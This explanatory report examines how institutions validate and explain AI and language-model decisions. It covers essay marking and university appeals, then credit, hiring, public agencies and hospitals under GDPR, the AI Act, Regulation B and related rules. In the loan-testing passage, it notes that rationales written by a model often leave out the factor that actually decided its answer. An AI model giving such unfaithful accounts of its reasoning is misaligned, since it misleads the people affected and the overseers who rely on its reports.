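Here $M$ is the machine's mark, $T$ is that long-run human average, and $E$ means the average over all essays. Researchers cannot observe $T$ directly, but they can estimate the measure from essays that two people have marked. If $T$ has a variance of 1 and the machine's average squared error is 0.25, the result is 0.75. Unlike agreement with a single marker, this measure is not lowered by that marker's random errors. The guide sets no universal pass mark. It gives separate advice for values above 0.95, below 0.70 and in between, and recommends considering how much harm the machine's remaining errors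 could do. Like kappa, the measure cannot show that the machine assesses the right skill, because $T$ is still based on human marks.

In 2024, Casabianca and colleagues at ETS extended this work to language models. They compared four ways of scoring an essay and listed the evidence each would need, under headings such as test content, relation to other measures, consequences and fairness. All four need some of the same evidence, such as an expert review of scores and responses at every score level. The table shows the extra evidence Williamson lists for the less transparent methods.

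| Scoring method | Where the score comes from | Additional evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human markers | Judgement against the rubric | None: this is the baseline |
| Features designed for the construct | A model fitted to human marks, with features that people can interpret | None of the additions for language models |
| General language features or a language model's internal numbers | A model fitted to human marks, with features that people cannot readily interpret | Reasons for choosing the features; expert review of saliency results for bias; saliency comparisons between groups; a report on the language model's training data |
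| Generative model | A prompt, with no fitted scoring formula | Reasons for choosing the model and prompt; consistency of scores over time; the effect of variation on reliability; review of the chain of thought; saliency and fairness tests; a report on the training data |

The list gets longer because each step away from readable features leaves an expert less to inspect directly. An expert can object that a feature in e-rater has little to do with good writing. If the model is fitted to uninterpretable features, the expert has to rely more on the quality of the human marks used to train it. A prompted generative model lacks even this link to human marks, since nobody has fitted it to predict them. Casabianca and colleagues therefore ask for more evidence from outside the model, including stricter checks on fairness.

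A customer using a closed API would struggle to collect all of this evidence. The provider may withhold the training data and the original chain of thought, and may retire the model before anyone can measure its consistency over several years. A stored copy of an open-weight model would allow repeated tests and gradient-based saliency, but such models often lack an adequate report on their training data.

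A provider that completed the whole list would have a much better case than one that reported only kappa. But chains of thought and saliency values have the weaknesses described earlier, so they should count for less than tests that change the essay and measure how the score changes.

Casabianca and colleagues tested their framework on GPT-4 as a marker for a high-stakes writing test. They judged the evidence too weak to report its scores unless GPT-4 worked alongside e-rater, human markers or both. They wanted better evidence that GPT-4 would give the same scores again, and a larger sample for comparing its scores with human marks. A newer model might well do better, but the exam provider would have to show this on the test in question.

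They also doubt that a ready-made model saves as much money as customers hope. Sending essays to it takes little work, but validation is slow and expensive. If a language test uses the same type of task with a similar population for years, one validation can support many scores. An English exam board that sets new questions every summer gets less use out of each validation. This is one of Williamson's reasons for expecting AI marking to be more viable in some qualifications than in others.

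In 2024, Johnson and Zhang had GPT-4o score essays without any marked examples and predict each writer's race or ethnicity. It was better at predicting race or ethnicity than at predicting the essay's score. The differences between its marks and human marks also varied with the predicted group. Johnson and Zhang concluded that the features which identified a writer's group seemed to be connected with the unfairness in the marks, but they could not determine what those features were. Removing candidates' names from the scripts would not have removed the information about ethnicity, although the study does not prove that GPT-4o used ethnicity to decide the scores.

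### International guidelines for automated scoring

In 2025, the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers issued guidelines for testing organisations in many countries. The guidelines list five marking arrangements, from fully automated with no human review to fully human. In the other three, people review some of the machine's marks, mark some responses themselves, or mark every response in addition to the machine.

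Under the guidelines, a testing organisation should choose an arrangement for each test according to how well each method scores and how much is at stake, and document its reasons. It should explain how the scoring system relates to what the test is meant to measure, train the system on a representative sample of carefully marked responses if it needs training, and check the results for validity, reliability and fairness. It should also plan how it will deal with scoring errors and disruptions.

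This last requirement may help a candidate more than a general promise of transparency. If a model mis-scores a group of essays, the organisation should already know who can stop the release of results and how people will re-mark the scripts. Without a plan, it would have to decide this while candidates were waiting for university places.

Parts of the guidelines fit older engines better than language models. The guidelines describe scoring in three stages, in which the software standardises the text, extracts features, and uses a statistical model to turn the features into a score. A prompted language model has no separate list of features for an expert to check before the score is calculated. A split system such as AnalyticScore follows the three stages more closely, because an examiner can inspect the labels before the formula turns them into a mark.

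Under another guideline, scores should come from transparent, ethical and "bias-free" methods that internal and external experts, or expert systems, can explain and evaluate. No marking method, human or automated, can be guaranteed completely free of bias. The guideline would be more useful if it said that organisations should state how large a difference between groups they had tested for and what they would do if they found one. An external expert evaluating a closed model would also need access that the customer may be unable to provide. The guidelines are professional advice without legal force, unlike the EU's AI Act, which classes AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk.

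### Academic judgement at universities

Ofqual's marking rules do not cover university degrees. Students in England and Wales who have completed their university's complaints procedure can usually complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA). Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the OIA cannot consider any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement, so it does not re-mark essays. It can examine whether the university followed its procedures and treated the student fairly.

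The exclusion makes sense when an expert has assessed the work. An adjudicator who does not know the subject should not replace a historian's opinion of a history essay. But if a university gives a student a language model's mark and no academic has assessed the essay, the exclusion has no expert opinion to protect. The student could reasonably argue that her complaint is about the procedure. This is an inference from the exclusion's purpose, and the OIA or a court might disagree.

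Williamson's paper supports the inference. It uses Hinchcliffe's definition of academic judgement as a cognitive activity directed at the product of another person's cognitive activity, such as a student's essay. A system without concepts or cognitive activity could not exercise such judgement. Williamson concludes that no current AI system exercises it, even if its marks closely match an academic's. Some philosophers would dispute this account of AI, but the university would have difficulty even if they were right, because it could not readily point to an academic who had reached the judgement.

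An essay rubric leaves much more undecided than a multiple-choice answer key, which settles every mark. A university might argue that academics' judgement is already in the mark because they wrote the rubric and the prompt, but this is more convincing for multiple-choice tests than for essays. For example, "uses evidence effectively" does not specify whether one student's three quotations support her argument, so someone has to read the essay to find out.

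The position is less clear when a lecturer approves the model's marks. Legal research that Williamson cites treats AI as the decision-maker if a person automatically implements its decision without challenging it. A lecturer who approves 200 essay marks in half an hour spends nine seconds on each essay, which is too little time to judge it. A lecturer who reads an essay and decides on a mark before comparing it with the model's has made a judgement, even if the two marks are identical.

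An approval button would therefore not be enough. The university could record who read the essay, what mark they gave before seeing the model's, and why the final mark differed, if it did. The student could then ask the lecturer for reasons, and a complaints panel could check whether the review had taken place. A chain of thought or a trace of the model's activations would not replace this record, because neither records an academic's assessment.

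A university can still use a model to comment on drafts. Tate and colleagues advised against using AI for high-stakes final marks or to replace teachers' evaluation, and Kortemeyer found that it could give useful feedback on open-ended answers but might not be ready for high-stakes assessment. Both drew these conclusions in 2024 from models that newer ones have since overtaken. Even with newer models, a final mark carries higher stakes than a comment on a draft, which a student can ignore.

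### What human review can correct

A right to human review is useful only if the review is done well. As mentioned earlier, people may be worse at checking work than at doing it. Williamson lists two risks when an examiner reviews a mark given by AI. The examiner may stay too close to that mark, which psychologists call anchoring, or may approve it without properly considering the essay.

A high approval rate does not show whether this is happening. If lecturers accept 98% of a model's marks, the model may be very accurate, or the lecturers may not be reading carefully. A university could find out by planting errors. A panel of experienced markers would first agree marks for 60 essays. The university would then attach a wrong AI mark to each and mix them in with the ordinary reviews. If reviewers corrected 24 of the 60, their detection rate would be 40%. With 500 real errors of the same kind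 among 10,000 essays, about 300 would survive the review. (The university would have to restore the agreed marks before it released any results.)

The university could run a second set of reviews in which lecturers mark the same 60 essays without seeing the AI's marks. If they reached the agreed mark on 48 of them, seeing the wrong mark first would appear to do considerable harm. These numbers are invented, but the comparison would test the procedure the university actually uses, including its time limits and the screen that shows the marks.

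Independent marking avoids anchoring but takes almost as long as marking without AI. Suppose an examiner needs 12 minutes to mark an essay and four to review a model's mark. For 10,000 essays, independent marking takes 2,000 hours and reviewing takes about 667. The institution turned to AI to save those roughly 1,333 hours, but if the shorter review misses 60% of the errors, it is accepting those errors in return for the time.

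Checking a sample is cheaper still. If examiners check 500 of the 10,000 essays, they can estimate how often the model goes wrong, but they can correct errors only in those 500. Williamson also discusses a more distant form of oversight, in which specialists monitor only the statistics of automatically marked questions. They might notice a sudden fall in scores on one question, but they would be unlikely to notice that a model had missed an unusual but valid argument in one candidate's essay.

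Review on request costs less because people look only at disputed scripts, but it helps only candidates who know they can appeal and decide to do so. Candidates whose marks are too high have little reason to complain, so appeals also tend to miss the model's errors in their favour. An institution that relies on appeals also needs people to check a random sample of scripts.

When the candidate whose essay got a 3 appeals, the examiner should mark the essay before seeing the model's mark or comment. If the examiner gives it a 4, the board can correct the candidate's result and then investigate whether the same error affected others. If the examiner also gives it a 3, the candidate can at least get reasons from a person who has read her essay.

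## How lenders, employers, hospitals and public agencies have responded

An exam candidate in England can get reasons for her mark from an examiner who has read her essay, because Ofqual requires a human marker. Someone refused a bank loan often has no equivalent guarantee. Lenders, employers, hospitals and public agencies are subject to other laws, some of which entitle the person to reasons, while others require the institution to compare its results between groups. None of the laws, rulings and guidance below requires a mechanistic explanation, so in principle an institution can comply with many of them while using a closed API. It usually runs into simpler problems, such as proving that the reasons it gave were the real ones or running the same model again a year later.

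### A refused phone contract in Austria

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as a poor risk. When she asked for the basis of the rating, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that suggested very good credit and a statement that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It refused to disclose anything more, citing a trade secret.

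Her case depended on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must let the person express her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

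In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) recognised a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. A company cannot satisfy this right by sending a complex formula or a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible, and it cannot use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted much more, including the formula, the customer's value for each factor and a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding year. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might instead accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

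This is the third of the four questions about explanation in the first section, and an API customer can often answer it. Suppose a lender uses a closed model to approve or refuse loans, and the model refuses an applicant who earns €24,000. The lender changes only the income and sends each version 100 times:

| Income on the application | Approvals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| €24,000 | 4 |
| €27,000 | 31 |
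| €30,000 | 88 |

The lender can truthfully tell her that an income of €30,000 would probably have led to approval. But if changing her job title from "janitor" to "caretaker" also produced 88 approvals, an explanation that mentioned only income would omit a factor that affected the model's decision. The lender therefore also has to test factors it would be uncomfortable citing. A rationale written by the model would be weak evidence of the principles actually applied, since such rationales often omit the factor that decided the answer.

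The judgment also limits the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that relies on one must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A lender that rents a model has no weights to hand over, but under the GDPR an authority can demand information from a "processor", a company that handles personal data on another's behalf, as well as from the institution that made the decision. If the model's provider is acting as a processor, the authority could approach it directly.

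The right in Article 15 covers automated decisions, and an earlier CJEU judgment, *SCHUFA* (2023), makes it harder for an institution to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a score can itself count as the automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The rule would probably still not cover a decision by a loan officer who examines the application and reaches an independent view.

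### The AI Act's wider right and its uncertain start

The EU's AI Act gives people a second right to an explanation, which applies even if the decision was not fully automated. The Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk and lists many of them in Annex III, including recruitment, assessing creditworthiness and evaluating students' work. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, which reproduces the amended text, a person significantly affected by a decision that uses AI in one of these ways can ask the institution for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

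Suppose a loan officer refuses an application after reading a language model's summary of it. The bank could explain that the model summarised the documents and that the officer considered the applicant's debts too high. It could give this explanation as easily with a closed model as with an open-weight one. But if the officer relied mainly on a risk rating in the summary, the decision is based on a number that the officer cannot justify.

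The European consumer organisation BEUC wants explanations to be good enough for people to challenge a decision effectively (*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making*, 2026). According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 of the AI Act will probably have a limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right, so it matters most when a person makes the final decision with a model's help.

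It is not clear whether anyone can use Article 86 of the AI Act yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but shortly before then, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. The law firm Cuatrecasas says in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, that these sections will apply to systems used in fields such as education and employment from 2 December 2027. Another law firm, Cobalt, lists creditworthiness under the same date.

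Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended articles, contains no postponement for that chapter. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation therefore already exists. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines those systems, is in the postponed part. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the rules for Annex III systems under December 2027 and does not mention Article 86 separately. A bank could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, an applicant could reply that Annex III already names credit assessment, and a court will probably have to decide between them.

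The delay could last much longer for some systems. Systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change, a lender would lose the exemption when it had to replace a closed model that the provider had retired, while a lender that kept running the same stored copy of a model would keep it. The exemption would then favour old models over newer ones that might be more accurate.

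Two of the postponed duties directly affect explanations. Article 13 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for customers to interpret the output, and to provide instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limitations. Article 26 requires the institution using the system to assign competent people to oversee it, inform the people its decisions affect, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum would have been too short for the candidate in the appeal example, who asked about her mark after a year.

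An exam provider or lender that builds a scoring system on a general-purpose model may count as the system's supplier. It would then have to write the instructions, including how to interpret the output, even though it may be unable to examine the model. Article 53 of the Act offers some help by requiring providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation about the model's capabilities, limitations, architecture and training data. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

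The documentation describes the model in general and would not explain a particular refusal. Companies can also leave trade secrets out of it. Article 53 exempts most models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights from this requirement, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. An institution could therefore be entitled to more documentation about a closed model than about one it had downloaded.

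### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain individual refusals long before language models existed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give an applicant the specific reasons for turning her down. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, sets out the detailed rules. A lender can include the reasons in the refusal notice or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. She then has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains. Telling her that she did not reach the required score is not enough.

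The reasons must also describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. For traditional scorecards, which add up points for each factor, the CFPB's official interpretation of the rule describes a simple way to select them. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the largest shortfalls. In this invented example, the pass mark is 115:

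| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Income | 30 | 38 | 8 |
| Late payments | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 27 | 2 |
| **Total** | **87** | **120** | **33** |

The lender would tell the applicant that her credit history was too short and her income too low. A language model that goes straight from an application to a refusal doesn't assign points to each factor for the lender to compare. The lender could delete or edit parts of the application to estimate how much each one mattered, but the reasons would then come from an approximation of the model.

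The CFPB (2022) announced that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, even if they use complex algorithms. According to Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), the accompanying circular said that lenders may break the law if they use a model too complex for them to identify why they refused someone. The circular also warned lenders to validate any approximations they used to explain a model, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

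The bureau withdrew this circular, and a later one on the use of its sample forms, on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The circulars only interpreted Regulation B, which still requires lenders to give specific reasons even when they use a complex model. The rule is no easier to meet, but lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the regulator would apply it to a language model. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which advises lawyers acting for consumers, describes how they can still use withdrawn guidance in court (NCLC 2025).

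The safest solution seems to be the split design described earlier, in which a language model, closed or open-weight, extracts the income, debts and payment history from the applicant's documents and a scorecard decides. If the model misread a payslip, an applicant given the reason "income too low" would have a good chance of spotting the mistake.

A British survey suggests that many financial firms would struggle to describe the models they use. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority reported that 46% of responding firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, while 34% said they understood them completely. A third of all uses came from outside suppliers. Firms assessed their own understanding, and the survey covered all kinds of AI, most of which probably had little to do with lending decisions.

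### What bank supervisors expect of a rented model

Banks also have to satisfy supervisors that their models are sound, whether or not a customer complains. The main American guidance on this was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The other two federal bank regulators adopted the same text.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers models that a bank buys, and says the principles of good management still apply even when a supplier withholds its code, data or methods. Under the guidance, a bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and compare its outputs with what later happens. Where theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical.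 A bank could make such comparisons through a closed API, but it would have trouble learning much about the development data.

A footnote excludes generative AI from the guidance because it is new and changing quickly. A bank that scores borrowers with a simple regression therefore has guidance on how to validate a supplier's model, while one that uses a rented language model is only expected, in general terms, to manage its risks. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that the exclusion does not exempt generative AI from supervision. The guidance is not binding even for the models it covers, although regulators can act against illegal or unsafe practices that result from poor risk management. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

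The 2011 letter told banks to make contingency plans in case a supplier's model became unavailable. The revision's new section on suppliers omits this advice, which would have been useful to API customers because a closed language model may remain available for little more than a year.

### Teachers, a defendant and secret scores

Public agencies in the United States must also comply with the Constitution, which bars the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law. Two well-known cases applied this rule to scores whose calculation was a trade secret. Neither involved a language model, but each court had to decide how much a person needs to know to challenge a score.

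Houston's school district used a statistical system called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The company SAS calculated the scores and kept its source code secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers argued that they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. Their expert could not reproduce the scores, even with much more access to the code than any teacher would have had.

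The district had also told teachers that it would not correct an error in a single score. The calculation compared teachers with each other, so a correction meant rerunning the whole analysis, at considerable cost, and might change everyone else's score. The judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims but allowed this one to go to trial. In his view, the company could keep its trade secrets, and the proper remedy would be to overturn the policy of using secret scores for such decisions. The district settled later in 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

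The teachers in the Houston case needed a way to verify a score, which in practice meant that someone independent could recalculate it. The judge did not require SAS to publish anything or the district to use a system that teachers could understand. An agency could offer such recalculation with a stored open-weight model but not with a retired API model, although it would only confirm that the model had really produced the score.

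Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen his risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner would not disclose how it weighted the factors. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information used for the score, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

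The court did restrict future use of the score. Judges may not use it to determine whether a person goes to prison or for how long, and the report that contains it must carry written warnings. These disclose, among other things, that the method is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders. It is doubtful that the warnings help, because a judge who reads that a high score might be unreliable still does not know whether a particular score is wrong or how much to discount it.

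The two cases seem to differ largely because the score had more influence in Houston, where a low score could be the main reason for a dismissal. In Wisconsin the judge had independent reasons for the sentence. Neither ruling binds courts across the country, and an agency should not assume that access to the inputs will always be enough. The inputs to COMPAS were facts that Loomis could correct, but a benefit claimant who reads her own written statement learns much less about how a language model judged her.

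### Canada's terms for proprietary systems

Canada's federal government addressed proprietary software in advance through its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019 and has since been revised. The directive applies to federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people. A department first completes a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must also explain a refusal to the person concerned in plain language, including the main factors behind it.

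The directive also covers the contract with the supplier. A department that uses proprietary components must ensure that the government keeps the right to access and test them, including every released version, when needed for an audit, investigation or court case. The government must also be able to authorise outsiders to examine them, with safeguards against disclosure.

An ordinary API subscription gives a customer no such rights, so a department would have to negotiate access to old versions before using the service. Anthropic keeps the weights of its retired models, so it could in principle meet such a term, though a small department would have little bargaining power. An open-weight model solves this part of the problem if the department stores every version it uses.

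### Hiring audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers hiring software that scores or classifies job candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city. The notice has to list the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, but the employer does not have to tell a rejected candidate why the tool scored her as it did.

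For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and the combinations of the two:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate for the group}}{\text{selection rate for the most selected group}}$$

If the tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Both calculations need only the tool's results and the candidates' groups, so they work equally well for a closed model and an open-weight one. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

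The ratio is also hard to interpret because it does not account for qualifications. If the women who applied were better qualified on average, a tool that marked women down could still select men and women at the same rate, giving a ratio of 1. Matched pairs of CVs would reveal this, as they did in the experiments described earlier, but the law does not require them. The audit also does not have to cover age or disability.

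Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues searched 391 employers' websites and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it outweighs or overrides the other considerations, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with a poor impact ratio therefore has an incentive to conclude that a person makes the decisions.

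The city has not checked these conclusions closely. An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that the responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency relied heavily on complaints and had received only two in two years. Candidates who do not know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. An outcome audit is technically easy with a closed model, but New York's experience suggests that employers will often avoid one unless a regulator searches for the tools rather than waiting for complaints.

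### A hospital's X-ray reports

Health care has the strongest practical reason to avoid sending text to another company, because medical records are among the most sensitive data an institution holds. In 2023, Mukherjee and colleagues at the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health, a research hospital in Maryland, described using Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model derived from Meta's Llama, to extract findings such as a collapsed lung from written reports on chest X-rays. They ran the model on local computers because using ChatGPT would have meant sending patients' information to OpenAI.

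They compared its labels with those of two established programs built for the purpose. With radiologists' labels as the reference, Vicuna did about as well as both programs on nine of 11 findings. The model is now very old, but the result is evidence that even an early and fairly small model was adequate for this task. The team could not send the hospital's reports to ChatGPT, so they could not compare the two models on them.

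They gave privacy as their reason, and they did not examine Vicuna's activations to explain its labels. They had little need to, because a doctor who doubts the label "collapsed lung" can read the report and see whether the radiologist wrote that. A recommendation to send a patient home would be much harder to check this way.

The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston faced the same privacy problem and chose a closed model. It gave staff access to GPT-4 for research and administration through a private cloud service under its own control, and prohibited using the model in direct patient care. Both solutions keep patients' data out of a public service. Dana-Farber got a stronger general model, but the provider could retire it.

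European patients may have a weaker right to an explanation than borrowers. Article 86 of the AI Act covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage but not most diagnostic software. The Act regulates much of that software as part of a medical device, under rules that apply only from 2 August 2028. The GDPR allows fully automated decisions based on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This restriction does not apply when a doctor makes the decision, and the patient then depends on the doctor's ability to explain it.

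### Explaining one decision and testing many

The duties in these fields require an institution either to explain a single decision to the person affected or to measure the results across many people.

| Rule | What the institution must provide | Main difficulty with a closed API |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles actually applied | Showing that the stated principles are the real ones |
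| Regulation B | Specific principal reasons for refusing credit | A model that goes straight to a decision has no scored factors |
| Canada's directive | An explanation of a refusal, and official access to the system | Ordinary terms give no access to old versions |
| New York's Local Law 144 | Published impact ratios | None, if the employer keeps its results |

Each kind of duty catches errors that the other misses. Suppose a lender assesses 10,000 applications, half of them from native English speakers, and the model misreads a payslip in 50 of them, 25 in each group. Comparing approval rates would not reveal these errors, because they affect both groups equally. But an applicant who earns $60,000 and receives a letter saying that her income is too low can see that something has gone wrong.

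Suppose the model reads every payslip correctly but penalises non-native phrasing in applicants' written statements. The approval rate for non-native speakers falls from 40% to 36%, so 200 more of them are refused a loan. The lender's letters cite real debts or short credit histories, and no applicant could discover the pattern from her own letter. The lender could find it by comparing approval rates between the groups and then testing matched pairs.

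American credit law now relies much more on the first kind of duty. Since 1977 Regulation B had referred to an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. A final rule removed the test, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no such liability. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using the test in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

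NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* argues that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. Mortgage lenders must also follow the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this Act allows claims based on disproportionate effects.

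A lender would be unwise to stop testing its model in the meantime. The effects test concerned neutral practices with unequal results. If a matched-pair test shows that a model refuses more applicants when only their race changes, the practice is not obviously neutral, and the applicants could argue that the lender treated them differently because of race. Courts would have to decide whether an unintended preference in a model that nobody can fully explain counts as intentional discrimination. The lender's refusal letters would not help it much, because each would cite a reason that had not led the model to refuse a similar applicant of another race.

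The two kinds of duty also require different records. A lender that keeps its decisions and the relevant information about its applicants can compare approval rates years later, even if the provider has retired the model. But it can tell an applicant how much more she would have needed to earn only if it tested edited versions of her application while the model was still available.
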